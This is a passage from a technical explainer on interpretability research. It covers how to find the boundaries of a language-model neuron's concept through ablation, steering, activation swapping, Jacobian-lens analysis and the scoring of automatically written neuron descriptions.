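Keeping the whole distribution also revealed neurons, mostly for English, that an above-zero rule had missed. In Llama, these English neurons had an average gate output of 0.05 on English and 0.69 on the other six languages, and 70% of them had a negative average on English. The study calls them English neurons because it names each neuron after the smaller of the two sets of languages. "Responds to languages other than English" would describe the same numbers at least as well. The overlap shows how a neuron divides the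 languages, but the researcher still has to look at the activations to see which set it responds to.

### When a graded answer is more accurate

When average activation declines from group to group in steps that are small compared with the variation within each group, a graded description, such as "responds strongly to months and weakly to holidays", is better than a boundary. Any boundary would separate sentences that activate the neuron almost equally. A graded description also matches the neuron's effect on the model, since a holiday with an activation of 2.2 adds 55% as much of the output vector as a month with an activation of 4.0.

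A boundary describes the concept more accurately than a gradual scale does when a wide gap in the neuron's responses remains after the researcher tests intermediate cases. The calendar neuron needs both a scale and a boundary. It responds to named parts of the calendar, most strongly to months and least strongly to holidays, and hardly responds to durations or clock times.

The researcher should still check the neuron's average activation on individual words first, because the label "weakly holidays" would be wrong if the neuron fired strongly on some holidays and did not fire on the rest.

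## Does changing the neuron reveal the same concept as its inputs do?

"Named parts of the calendar" describes what makes the invented neuron fire. To find out how the neuron affects the model's predictions, a researcher can keep the text the same, change the neuron's activation and see which words become more or less likely. If those words are months, weekdays and holidays, the two kinds of evidence support each other. But a neuron can promote a concept that is broader or narrower than the one it detects, or one that seems unrelated.

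### Ablation, steering and swapping

The researcher runs the model on a prompt and records the probability of each possible next word. They then run it again but overwrite the neuron's activation at one or more tokens, so the later layers compute from the altered state. The difference between the two sets of probabilities is the effect of the change.

Zero ablation switches the neuron off by setting its activation to zero, which removes its whole contribution, a × w. Mean ablation instead sets the activation to the neuron's average over a dataset. Arora and colleagues, who mostly use the mean, warn that zeroing can produce activations unlike any the model normally has. For example, if a neuron's usual level is −1.5, zeroing it adds 1.5 × w at nearly every token, and the model may get worse at everything. Using the mean avoids this, but the mean depends on the dataset. A collection of diaries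 would give the calendar neuron a higher average than a collection of recipes would.

Steering raises or lowers a neuron's activation. Arora and colleagues multiply the activation by a number α. Setting α to 0 switches the neuron off, 1 changes nothing, 2 doubles the activation and −1 reverses its sign. Other researchers set the neuron to a fixed value, such as the 99th percentile of its activations.

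Swapping replaces a neuron's activation with its activation from another prompt. A researcher might record the calendar neuron's activation at "Easter" in "We visited at Easter", and then run "We met in June" with the neuron set to that value at "June". Huang and colleagues' test with years works this way. The advantage of swapping is that the model itself produced the value, although in a different sentence.

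If the calendar neuron's ordinary average is 0.1, these interventions change its activation by the following amounts:

| New activation | At "June" (normally 4.0) | At "weeks" (normally 0.4) | At "Paris" (normally 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | −4.0 | −0.4 | −0.1 |
| The average, 0.1 | −3.9 | −0.3 | 0 |
| Double the original | +4.0 | +0.4 | +0.1 |
| Fixed at 4.0 | 0 | +3.6 | +3.9 |
| The value from "Easter", 2.2 | −1.8 | +1.8 | +2.1 |

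Ablating the neuron can hardly change anything at "weeks", because the neuron is almost off there already. If ablation harms predictions after months but not after durations, the model uses the neuron after months. The lack of an effect after durations is what the low activations there would lead us to expect. Doubling the activation has the same limitation. To find out what the neuron would do outside its usual inputs, the researcher has to turn it on there, by setting its activation to a fixed value or swapping in its activation from another input.

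### Comparing effects inside and outside the concept

To look for a boundary in the outputs, the researcher needs prompts whose correct next word lies inside the concept ("The month after September is"), prompts whose next word falls just outside it ("Sixty seconds make one") and prompts about something else ("The capital of France is"). They apply the same intervention to the neuron on every prompt and measure how much the correct word's score changes. If the scores for months and "minute" change but the score for "Paris" does not, the neuron's output is about time in general. If all three scores fall by a similar amount, the intervention has probably damaged the model's predictions in general.

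The researcher should also make the same comparison with other neurons, changing each one so that it adds a vector of the same length. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks whose weights are random. Their title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. Because the standard analysis they used didn't correct for the number of places tested in the salmon's brain, some places seemed to respond to emotion. The same mistake is easy to make with neurons. If a researcher tested each of Qwen3-8B's 442,368 neurons for an effect on month names and accepted any result with at most a 1% probability of arising by chance, about 4,400 neurons would pass even if none had a real effect.

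### From an activation to a word's probability

We can predict part of the effect of changing the neuron with a short calculation, before running any experiment. The model scores each word by comparing the final state with a fixed direction, d, for that word.

1. Changing the activation by Δa adds Δa × w to the state s.
2. The word's score, or logit, was about s·d. It is now about (s + Δa × w)·d, so it has changed by Δa(w·d).
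3. The model converts logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing by the total. The odds of this word against a word whose logit stayed the same are therefore multiplied by e^(Δa(w·d)).

Turning the calendar neuron on where it is normally silent gives a Δa of about 4. With made-up values of w·d, the effect is:

| Word | w·d | Change in logit | Odds multiplied by |
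|---|---|---|---|
| October | 0.30 | 1.20 | 3.3 |
| Tuesday | 0.25 | 1.00 | 2.7 |
| minute | 0.02 | 0.08 | 1.08 |

These outputs have the same boundary as the inputs, at least for these three words. The neuron promotes a month and a weekday by similar amounts and barely affects a unit of time. Its effect on "October" would raise the word's probability from 5% to about 15% if no other score changed.

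The result also depends on which word the researcher compares "October" with. The odds of "October" against "Paris" might more than triple, but its odds against "Tuesday" increase by a factor of only 1.2, because the logit for "Tuesday" rises too. Someone who compared months only with weekdays could conclude that the neuron had almost no effect on months.

The calculation leaves out two things. Before scoring the words, the model rescales the final state, and the scale depends slightly on what the neuron added. More importantly, later layers also take the altered state as input, which changes their outputs. The direct effect is therefore nearly the whole effect for a neuron in the last layer, but it may be only a small part for a neuron in an early layer.

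The direct effect also applies only to the word immediately after the token. In ordinary text, the word after "June" is rarely another month. If the calendar neuron fires on "June" and helps the model predict "October" two sentences later, the calculation would miss this effect, which must pass through the attention blocks of later layers.

### Including the effect on later words

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, estimates the effects that pass through later layers as well. Anthropic researchers introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). A Jacobian is a grid of numbers showing how much each entry of one vector changes when each entry of another changes slightly. For each layer ℓ, the method computes

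J_ℓ = average of ∂(final state at token t′) / ∂(state after layer ℓ at token t).

The average covers every token t, every token t′ from t onward, and 1,000 prompts that resemble the model's training text. To interpret a neuron's output vector w, a researcher multiplies it by J_ℓ and compares the result with each word's direction d. The estimated change in a word's logit is then Δa(J_ℓw·d). The older method, the logit lens, omits J_ℓ and estimates the change as Δa(w·d), which amounts to assuming that a direction has the same meaning in every layer.

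Averaging over many prompts shows a neuron's general effect, which can differ from its effect in one sentence. For instance, in "any month except October", a neuron for October might make the model less likely to say "October". The J-lens would still list "October" if the neuron's output makes the word more likely in most contexts.

The lens can find concepts other than the next word. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five, the lens showed "halfway" and "done" at intermediate layers, though neither word was in the prompt or the reply.

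The J-lens has some drawbacks for finding a boundary. It covers only single-token words, so it could show "Tuesday" but not "Bastille Day". In roughly the first third of a model's layers, its word lists are mostly uninterpretable. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some token positions add noise to the average. Their revised version sorts a layer's activations into clusters, fits a separate Jacobian to each cluster and gives little weight to clusters that produce poor readings. In preliminary tests, it found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original.

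With the lens, a researcher can also swap concepts without choosing a neuron. The researcher measures how far the state points along the vectors for "June" and "Tuesday", exchanges the two amounts and leaves the rest of the state alone. If this changes the model's answer but ablating the calendar neuron does not, the model uses the concept and probably gets much of it from parts other than that neuron. Neuronpedia's *Jacobian Lens* provides ready-made lenses for 36 open models, and warns that swaps can easily go too far in smaller ones.

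### The neuron that adds "John"

In two studies published through Anthropic in November 2026, Shone and Dunlap used the J-lens to reconsider three reasons single neurons had seemed unpromising to study: they fire on unrelated inputs, the meaning of a direction appears to change between layers, and facts appear to be spread over many neurons. They looked at what each neuron adds to the model's state and tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers.

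Their "John" neuron, number 2760 in layer 28, has a negative activation on both the prompt about John the Ripper and the one about the fourth Gospel, so it subtracts w from the state. A researcher who listed the words that w promotes would therefore be listing words whose logits the neuron lowers on these prompts. If Δa were −4 and w·d for "John" were −0.30, the logit for "John" would rise by 1.20.

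"John" is still only a candidate for the neuron's concept. One way to test it is to compare the neuron's response to the fourth Gospel with its response to the third, whose traditional author is Luke, and its response to John the Ripper with its response to a password cracker of another name. If the neuron fires on all of these, it may respond to Gospels and password crackers in general and promote "John" even when that is the wrong answer. A question about John Lennon would show whether it also fires on other Johns.

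Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This finding is about what a neuron adds on a single occasion, so the same neuron can still add one concept when its activation is positive and a different one when it is negative, and it can fire on many kinds of text.

They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. This supports reading w in terms of words, which would be much less useful if the output meant "October" in one layer and something else a few layers later. The finding is a little surprising because the J-lens is meant to correct for changes between layers. The two are compatible if the changes are gradual, or if most of them happen in the early layers, where the J-lens also works poorly.

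### Why the two concepts can differ in breadth

Two vectors, g and u, determine when a neuron fires, and the neuron adds a third, w, when it does. Training adjusts all three to improve the model's predictions, but the design doesn't require them to correspond to the same class of words.

The output is also much less flexible than the input. The calendar neuron fires on both "June" and "Tuesday", but it always promotes months and weekdays in the same proportion, 0.30 to 0.25, whichever word it fired on. For the model to predict a month specifically, other neurons or attention heads have to promote months over weekdays.

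Suppose w·d for "Easter" is only 0.03. The neuron's activation at "Easter" is 2.2, which multiplies the odds of "October" by 1.9 and those of "Tuesday" by 1.7, but those of "Easter" by only 1.07. Holidays would then be part of the concept the neuron detects but not the one it promotes. A neuron can also promote a broader concept than it detects. For example, it might fire only on "December" but promote "snow", "holiday" and "winter".

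Researchers then have to decide whether to describe the neuron's inputs or its effects. Tigges and colleagues prioritize the neuron's role in the model's computation, which includes both what activates it and how later neurons use its output. They treat the similarity of the texts that activate it as secondary. For a safety monitor that watches for certain kinds of text, though, the inputs matter more.

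In their second study, Shone and Dunlap used neurons both to detect harmful text and to change a model's behaviour. They chose neurons by their strongest example passages, written descriptions and J-lens words, using either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding the neurons' output vectors changed the model's behaviour about as well as trained steering methods did.

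One possible reason for the weaker detection is that "harmful text" covers many subjects, so a neuron that fires on only some of them would miss the rest even if it were accurate on its own concept. The steering results show that neurons can have predictable effects on behaviour, but not that each neuron's inputs and outputs match, since the researchers had looked at both when choosing the neurons.

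### Years, weekdays and sums that end in 7

Arora and colleagues compared neurons' effects inside and outside a target class, using all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They ran Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on each sum and estimated how much each neuron contributed to the combined score of the five likeliest next tokens. They calculated this estimate, the neuron's attribution, by multiplying its activation by the slope of the combined score, which they computed after replacing the model's nonlinear functions with linear approximations. They then looked for neurons whose attribution depended on the sum's last digit or tens digit.

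Several of the neurons they found had descriptions about time. The percentages below are average attributions as a share of the combined score:

| Neuron and pole | What its written description mentions | Target class | Inside the class | Outside it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 28, 10436, negative | Years ending in 7, in texts about presidents or history | Sum ends in 7 | 1.70% | 0.00% |
| Layer 28, 10436, positive | Days of the week | Sum ends in 6 | 0.36% | 0.12% |
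| Layer 28, 3626, negative | Dates, such as "25" | Sum ends in 3 | 1.24% | 0.00% |
| Layer 24, 8034, positive | History, notably Lyndon B. Johnson | Tens digit is 6 | 0.70% | 0.02% |

For the negative pole of neuron 10436, a randomly chosen sum ending in 7 had a 99% chance of having a higher attribution than a randomly chosen sum with another ending. The neuron's description highlights the digits "201" and "179" just before a final 7, though someone who read only the description would probably call it a neuron for years. The simplest explanation for both the years and the sums is that the neuron fires where a 7 should come next. Unlike "years", that concept excludes 2016 and includes 30 + 7.

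The case for the positive pole is much weaker. The pole also contributes on sums with other endings, and the link between weekdays and sums that end in 6 is unclear. Johnson was president in the 1960s, which may explain why the description of a neuron for a tens digit of 6 is about him.

Arora and colleagues checked whether their search would find patterns that probably aren't there. A sum's remainder after division by 3, 7 or 9 has no simple connection with its last digit, and no neuron came close to tracking those remainders, which makes the last-digit results harder to dismiss as products of a large search. The attributions are still estimates based on slopes. A researcher could confirm one by setting neuron 10436 to its average and checking whether the model's accuracy fell on 18 + 19 but not on 18 + 18.

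### From a city to its state's capital

In another experiment, Arora and colleagues intervened directly, using 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The model has to get from Dallas to Texas, then to Austin. For this question, they found 257 neurons with high attributions, picked 23 whose descriptions seemed meaningful, and sorted them into six groups with names such as "Texas", "state" and "say a capital". They then multiplied each group's activations by a number between −4 and 4.

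Suppressing the two "Texas" neurons made the model name the capital of a different state. This changed which state the model chose but not the kind of answer it gave, so the output also helps show where the concept ends. If the model had replied "Dallas" or produced nonsense, "Texas" would have been a poor label for the neurons' effect.

Changing the six "state" neurons did not alter the top answer, so they may have little to do with the task despite their descriptions. But the probability of "Austin" could have fallen a lot without another word overtaking it.

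The researchers then tested a single "say a capital" neuron on all 50 questions. It is described as responding to the word "is" in statements about state capitals. By varying its activation between zero and twice the original, they could change the model's top answer from the capital to the state in most cases, such as from "Austin" to "Texas". The neuron therefore affects the model's answer, but every question was about the capital of an American state. Asking "What is the capital of France?" would test whether the concept includes national capitals, and asking "What is the largest city in Texas?" would test whether it includes cities that aren't capitals.

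### Forcing neurons to extreme values

A multiplier of 4 or −4 can push a neuron well outside its normal range, and the model's response may then be weak evidence of what the neuron ordinarily does. The *Neuron Persona Library* pushed each neuron in Qwen3-8B up and down and asked the model "Who are you?" The strongest push added a vector 1.25 times as long as the model's typical state. An incoherent reply led to another attempt with a weaker push, and each neuron and direction took more than two attempts on average. Under strong pushes, about a third of the replies changed when the only difference was which prompts the computer processed together.

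In 34,220 of the 884,736 final replies, the model described itself as someone or something other than an AI. When neuron 271 in layer 7 was pushed up, it described itself as a smallpox virus. This hints at the neuron's subject but doesn't show how broad the concept is, since it could be smallpox, viruses or disease in general.

Harada and Hamada (2026), in *Psychological Concept Neurons*, kept each neuron within values the model had produced, but changed very many neurons at once. They used 60 short statements from a personality questionnaire, each belonging to one of five traits, such as extraversion or agreeableness. Their main model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, had to name the trait that a statement described.

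For each trait, they ranked neurons by how well their activations separated its statements from the others, and selected the top 30%. They set the neurons for a target trait to their 99th percentile on that trait's statements, and the neurons for a trait they wanted to suppress to their 1st percentile on statements about other traits. They measured the effect in two ways:

- A linear classifier read the trait from the model's internal state. For some traits, its answer switched to the target in more than 80% of trials, and in the best cases it rarely switched to any other trait.
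- The model named the trait in words. Here the intervention shifted the answers by up to roughly 50%, the effect varied more between traits, and the answer sometimes moved to a trait that was neither the original nor the target.

Harada and Hamada conclude that controlling a model's internal representation of a concept doesn't give the same control over the model's output. The classifier result is less impressive because the researchers chose neurons that separated the five traits, so forcing those neurons to extreme values was likely to move a classifier trained to separate the same traits. The spillover in the model's answers is better evidence about the boundaries between the concepts, and it suggests they are less sharp than the classifier makes them look.

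The experiment provides little evidence about any single neuron, because 30% of one layer in this model is more than 4,000 neurons. With only 60 statements, the 99th percentile for a trait is close to the highest value among about a dozen examples. Each neuron may well reach that value in ordinary text, but thousands of them probably never do so at once.

It is safer to set a single neuron's activation to several values within its normal range and check whether the effect grows steadily. In the logit calculation, increases of 1, 2 and 4 in the calendar neuron's activation raise the logit of "October" by 0.3, 0.6 and 1.2. If the logit of "minute" rises only when the activation reaches 40, that is poor evidence that the concept includes units of time.

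### When the output does not change

A model may use a neuron even if ablating it has no visible effect. Suppose the logit for "October" is 3.0 higher than the logit for the next most likely token, which gives odds of 20 to 1, and the calendar neuron contributes 1.2 of that difference. Ablation reduces the difference to 1.8, or odds of 6 to 1. The model still answers "October", so a researcher who counted only correct answers would miss the change.

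Facts often have this kind of support from several sources. Shone and Dunlap found that you usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, and that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. For "The month after September is", they might include neurons for autumn, months and the number ten.

Other neurons may also compensate by contributing more when one neuron is off. Shone and Dunlap's result doesn't distinguish this from overlap, in which the other neurons contribute the same amount as before and that is enough. A researcher could tell the two apart by recording later neurons' activations during the ablation. If some activations rise and add to the logit of "October", those neurons are compensating.

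The choice of prompts may also make a neuron seem to have no effect. A neuron that carries the month forward to a later sentence will seem useless if the researcher measures only the next word. A model can also keep the knowledge even when its output does change. Most of the methods that Shone and Dunlap tested for making models forget hazardous information appeared to hide it instead of removing it.

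Ablating a group of neurons can reveal effects that ablating one does not. Arora and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on subject-verb agreement ("The parents are", "The parent is") and found that about 200 neurons accounted for nearly all of the neurons' contribution to the model's preference for the correct verb. The preference largely disappeared when they set those 200 neurons to their average values, but remained almost intact when they did this to all the other neurons instead.

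The same approach could help with the calendar neuron. The researcher would find other neurons that promote months and weekdays, ablate them, and compare the model's predictions with the calendar neuron on and off. If the calendar neuron now clearly changes the predictions for "October" and "Tuesday" but not for "minute", the other neurons caused the earlier null result.

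## How accurate are written descriptions of a neuron's concept?

Testing one neuron as thoroughly as the invented calendar neuron takes hours, and a model can have hundreds of thousands of neurons. Researchers who want a description of every neuron therefore have a language model write the descriptions, then use a model to score how well each one predicts the neuron's activations. A description that is much too broad or too narrow can still score high, depending on the scoring formula and the test passages.

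### GPT-4 describes the neurons of GPT-2 XL

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced the method that most later work builds on. They applied it to GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model, in three steps:

1. GPT-4 reads the passages where the neuron fires most strongly, with the activation at each token, and writes a short description.
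2. GPT-4 then gets only the description and a set of passages, and predicts the neuron's activation at every token on a scale from 0 to 10. This step is the simulation.
3. The score is the correlation between the real activations a and the simulated activations s over all the tokens:

r = Σ(a − ā)(s − s̄) / √(Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(s − s̄)²),

where ā and s̄ are the averages. A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the activations, and 0 means that they have no linear relation to them. For the description "month names", GPT-4 might predict 10 at "June" in "We met in June" and 0 at the other words. Predicting 5 and 0 would score just as well, because correlation ignores scale.

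According to OpenAI's summary of the project, the vast majority of the descriptions scored poorly, and people wrote better ones than GPT-4 did. Huang and colleagues count about 1,700 neurons out of 307,200 with a description that scored at least 0.8. Scores improved when GPT-4 suggested possible counterexamples and revised its description after seeing how the neuron responded to them, in effect testing near misses. According to the paper's credits, Leo Gao, one of the researchers, noticed that the descriptions were too broad.

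### Training a model to write descriptions

Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, extended the method to a newer model, with separate descriptions for each neuron's positive and negative poles. They work at Transluce, a research organisation. Their most effective change was to generate many descriptions and keep the one with the highest score. For one neuron in the last layer, five attempts scored as follows:

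| Description (shortened) | Score |
|---|---|
| Word fragments such as "ab", "stab", "LAB" and "CAB" | 0.86 |
| Certain capital letters, especially "A" and "B" | 0.28 |
| Mentions of stability, reliability or quality | 0.08 |
| Specific delimited terms, often technical | 0.04 |
| Terms from technical information or official documents | 0.01 |

The third description shows how a model can mistake a spelling for a meaning, since "stable" contains "ab". The researchers could easily have ended up with one of the bad descriptions if they had accepted the first one they got.

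Choi and colleagues then trained GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on the best of 50 descriptions for each of 2,000 neurons. The trained model wrote 25 descriptions for each pole of every neuron, and the researchers again kept the best. The main differences from the earlier work were:

| | Bills and colleagues | Choi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model described | GPT-2 XL, 307,200 neurons | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 458,752 neurons |
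| Describer | GPT-4 with a prompt | GPT-4o-mini with extra training |
| Format of the examples | A list of tokens and activations | Ordinary text with the strongest tokens highlighted |
| Simulator | GPT-4 with a prompt | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with extra training |
| Passages for scoring | 5 of the strongest, 5 random | 20 of the strongest, 5 random |
| Average score | 0.15 | 0.61, on a sample of 100 neurons |

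Much of the increase from 0.15 to 0.61 comes from using a trained simulator rather than from better descriptions. When Choi and colleagues scored the same descriptions with a larger Llama model that was prompted but not trained to simulate neurons, the average fell to 0.38. It is hard to tell how much of the remaining difference comes from better descriptions, because the neurons and the test passages also changed.

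A comparison with a human expert is more informative, because the expert and the model described the same 100 neurons. The expert's descriptions averaged 0.55 with the trained simulator and 0.34 with the untrained one, and the automatic descriptions scored slightly higher with both. However, the expert tried only about three descriptions per neuron, compared with the model's 25. The result suggests that automatic descriptions predict strong activations about as well as a person's. They are also far cheaper, at about 4.6 cents per neuron. The expert spent about 3.6 minutes on one pole of each neuron, and at that pace describing both poles of every neuron would take about 55,000 hours.

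Most of the scoring passages were among the neuron's strongest, so the scores provide little information about weaker activations or about related text that doesn't activate the neuron. Choi and colleagues list both as problems. When they tested a tool based on the descriptions, they found that steering in particular needs descriptions that exclude related contexts where the neuron does not fire. They also found "bible" neurons that activated on text unrelated to the Bible.

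### Checking the descriptions that scored best

Huang and colleagues tested 300 of GPT-4's descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons, all with a score of at least 0.8. Only about 0.6% of neurons had a description that good. They looked for two kinds of error:

- **False positives**, where the description predicts that the neuron will fire and it doesn't. GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the description and wrote a sentence around each. The researchers ran the sentences through GPT-2 XL and checked whether the neuron fired on the word.
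- **False negatives**, where the neuron fires on something that the description leaves out. The researchers searched a large corpus for pieces of text that fired the neuron, and asked GPT-3.5 whether each one fitted the description.

The test sentences were checked by hand; over 95% were valid, and the wrong or ambiguous ones were removed. On average, a neuron did not fire on about a third of the words its description covered (precision 0.64), and about half of the text that did make it fire was outside the description (recall 0.50). The F1 score was 0.56, compared with 0.00 for descriptions assigned to neurons at random, so the descriptions were informative but far from accurate.

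Two of the descriptions were about time. The table shows one correct prediction and one error of each kind for both:

| Description | Correct | False positive | False negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| "days of the week" | "every Wednesday evening" | "Thursday is usually reserved for grocery" shopping | A sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence |
| "years, specifically four-digit years" | Castro taking power in 1959 | An event in 2003 | A sentence about revamping a website |

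The weekday neuron also fired consistently for "Google" and "Facebook" after the word "on", and the weekdays it missed did not follow "on". The sentence "They arrive on foot" would help detect the same confound for the calendar neuron. A better description of the weekday neuron might be "names after 'on', including weekdays", although its response to "every Wednesday evening" suggests that "on" isn't strictly necessary.

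Some false negatives were opposites of the described concept. GPT-4 had described one neuron as responding to small or minor changes, so Huang and colleagues wrote pairs of sentences that differed in a single adjective, such as "a minor turning point" and "a major turning point". The neuron activated similarly on both, so "the size of a change" would have been a more accurate description. At least 6 of the 100 descriptions they inspected for false negatives had errors involving opposites. Most false negatives, though, were unrelated to the description.

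Descriptions of a word's form, such as its spelling, had a precision of 0.78, compared with 0.62 for other descriptions. One likely reason is that it is clearer which words descriptions of form cover.

These error rates depend on counting any activation above zero as firing. If many of the unexplained firings were weak, a higher threshold would improve recall, but it would also lower precision wherever the neuron responds only weakly to inputs that fit the description. The choice of threshold can't account for inputs that fit the description but don't activate the neuron at all.

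### Why a wrong description can score 0.8

Huang and colleagues explain the gap between GPT-4's scores and theirs with a hypothetical neuron that fires only on "2000" and has the description "the years 2000 and 2001". Half of the description is wrong. But the scoring passages are the five strongest, which all contain "2000", and five random ones. If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random passages does is

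1 − 0.999⁵ ≈ 0.5%.

In the other 99.5% of cases, a simulator that follows the description exactly can still get a perfect score. Huang and colleagues' own test would reveal the mistake immediately, because it draws examples from the description and about half of them would contain "2001".

Among the 300 neurons, the F1 score had a correlation of about −0.1 with GPT-4's score, so a GPT-4 score of 0.95 was no better a sign of an accurate description than one of 0.8. GPT-4's score may still be useful in general, since all 300 descriptions had GPT-4 scores between 0.8 and 1, and a correlation is hard to detect in such a narrow range.

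*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) also shows that, in the same data, predictions can score well by identifying a neuron's strongest passages without identifying which words in them matter. OpenAI's files list each neuron's five strongest passages first, so Chen wrote a rule that predicts activity at every token of the first five passages and nowhere else. Across 400 neurons, this rule averaged 0.227, while GPT-4's simulations averaged 0.160. GPT-4 did not know the order of the passages, so it could not have used this rule, but the comparison shows that a score of around 0.2 is not, by itself, evidence for a description.

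A better check is to give the simulator another neuron's description. When Chen did this with Jev, a commercial model, its average score on the 400 neurons fell from 0.197 to 0.017, so GPT-4's descriptions must have helped with the predictions. Chen recommends that researchers report each score alongside the best score a rule can reach without using the description.

### Testing the descriptions by swapping activations

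Huang and colleagues also tested whether the model uses the neurons for the concepts in their descriptions. They chose concepts that many descriptions mention, including numbers, verbs, locations and time expressions, and wrote two tasks for each. About 0.3% of the descriptions, or roughly 900 neurons, concerned time expressions. The tasks for these were:

- **Verb tense:** "They play piano every day, so I believe yesterday they also" should lead to "played".
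- **Next day:** "Yesterday was Wednesday, February 1st 2020. Today is" should lead to "Thursday".

Each task used 256 pairs of prompts that differed only in the word for the concept. In each pair, a set of neurons' activations from one prompt replaced those in the other. For example, putting activations from a prompt about Friday into one about Wednesday should change the answer from "Thursday" to "Saturday". The measure was the share of pairs in which the answer changed as expected.

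The researchers chose neurons in three ways: at random, by GPT-4's score for a description that mentions the concept, and by how well the neurons' activations matched the concept's words in the test prompts. They varied the size of the set from 1% of the neurons to all of them. The neurons chosen by activation had by far the largest effect. Those chosen by description had about as much effect as random neurons, except on numbers, where they had more effect than random neurons but still far less than those chosen by activation.

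This is strong evidence against using these descriptions to decide which neurons to edit. It is weaker evidence that any particular description is wrong about the neuron's inputs, because a neuron can fire on weekdays even if other parts of the model produce the next day. A neuron may also fail a task because the model uses it for another purpose. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that each failed task should lower our confidence in a description.

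Swapping a single neuron did not change the answer as expected in any of the tasks. In the first layer, where small sets worked best, the 20% of neurons with the best-matching activations (more than a thousand neurons) produced about 80% of the full effect. The tests counted only complete changes of answer, so they may have missed smaller effects of single neurons.

### Descriptions with no clear boundary

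Some descriptions are too vague for anyone to test their breadth. Huang and colleagues quote the description "years, mostly from the 1980s and 2000s", which leaves it unclear whether the neuron should fire on 1995. Another description is "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods". A neuron that fires on question marks would fit the first half of that description but contradict the second.

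More than 30% of GPT-4's descriptions contain the phrase "related to". For a calendar neuron, "months and related words" could mean months and their abbreviations, all calendar words, or any word that tends to appear near a month, such as "birthday".

Huang and colleagues suggest a formal language, such as a programming language, as an alternative. A program could list the twelve months and their abbreviations without ambiguity. A program that distinguishes the month in "May was wet" from the verb in "May I come in?" would be harder to write, so this approach works best for concepts that depend on spelling.

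The breadth of a description also depends on which examples the describer reads. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* compared descriptions of sparse-autoencoder features based on the strongest examples with descriptions based on examples from the whole range of activations. The strongest examples led to short, specific descriptions that were less accurate at lower activations. Examples from the whole range led to descriptions that covered more of the feature's behaviour but were sometimes too broad to be useful.

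### Scores that favour the wrong breadth

Suppose a researcher tests a neuron on 1,000 tokens. It fires on 20 of them: 12 month names and 8 other calendar names, such as "Tuesday" and "Easter". It does not fire on 60 other time words, such as "later" and "minute", or on the remaining 920 tokens, which have nothing to do with time. The correct description is "calendar names". "Months" is too narrow and "time words" is too broad, but several common measures barely distinguish one of them from the correct answer:

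| Measure | Months | Calendar names | Time words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Recall | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| F1 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Correlation | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| Accuracy | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| AUC | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Difference in average activation | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.25 |

(The neuron's activation here is 1 when it fires and 0 otherwise.)

The description "time words" has low precision because only 20 of the 80 time words fire the neuron, while "months" covers only 12 of the 20 firings. Accuracy, the share of all 1,000 tokens that a description classifies correctly, is high for every candidate because most tokens are unrelated to time. Even a description that never predicted firing would be 98% accurate.

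AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a token that fires the neuron fits the description better than one that does not, with ties counting as half. "Time words" gets 0.97 because its 60 mistakes are few compared with the 980 tokens that do not fire the neuron. The difference in average activation compares tokens inside the description with those outside it. "Months" is almost perfect on this measure because the 8 firings it misses hardly change the average of the 988 tokens outside the description.

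*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* used two tests to check 18 measures for these biases. Both tests start with inputs labeled by whether they belong to the correct concept.

- The **Missing Labels test** removes each of these labels with a probability of one half, which makes the concept too specific.
- The **Extra Labels test** adds about as many labels again, on random inputs, which makes it too generic.

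A good measure should give the altered concept a lower score. A measure passed if its score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by more than 0.001 for over 90% of neurons. The researchers used real units from image and language models as well as simulated neurons that matched a concept perfectly.

| Result | Measures |
|---|---|
| Passed both tests | F1, intersection over union, correlation, cosine similarity, area under the precision-recall curve |
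| Failed Missing Labels (can't detect a concept that is too specific) | Precision, difference in average activation, and versions of AUC and balanced accuracy that predict the concept from the neuron |
| Failed Extra Labels (can't detect a concept that is too generic) | Recall, AUC, balanced accuracy, and correlation on a mixture of top and random inputs |
| Failed both | Accuracy and rank correlation |

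Two other measures gave inconclusive results. Most of the failures occurred because concepts are rare. When the simulated neurons fired on more than 10% of inputs, every measure except recall passed the Extra Labels test. When they fired rarely, the extra labels were too few to affect measures such as accuracy and AUC.

Extra labels lowered the correlation for 99.9% of real neurons on a uniform sample, but for only 60% on a sample with half of its inputs from the top 0.2% of activations. Bills and colleagues calculated their scores on this second kind of sample, as did Choi and colleagues. Those scores could therefore fail to show that a description was too broad, as in Huang and colleagues' example of the years 2000 and 2001.

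Random labels are a simplified version of a real mistake, because the words that "time words" adds to "calendar names" are related rather than random. When the researchers replaced the random additions with real broader categories, they got essentially the same results.

### The inputs that should not fire the neuron

Even F1 can't detect an overly broad description if the test contains no related inputs that leave the neuron silent. Suppose the researcher in the example replaces the 60 other time words with random text that doesn't mention time. "Time words" now covers the 20 tokens that fire the neuron and nothing else, so its precision and recall are both 1. It ties with "calendar names" on every measure in the table. Adding some of the near misses back separates the two:

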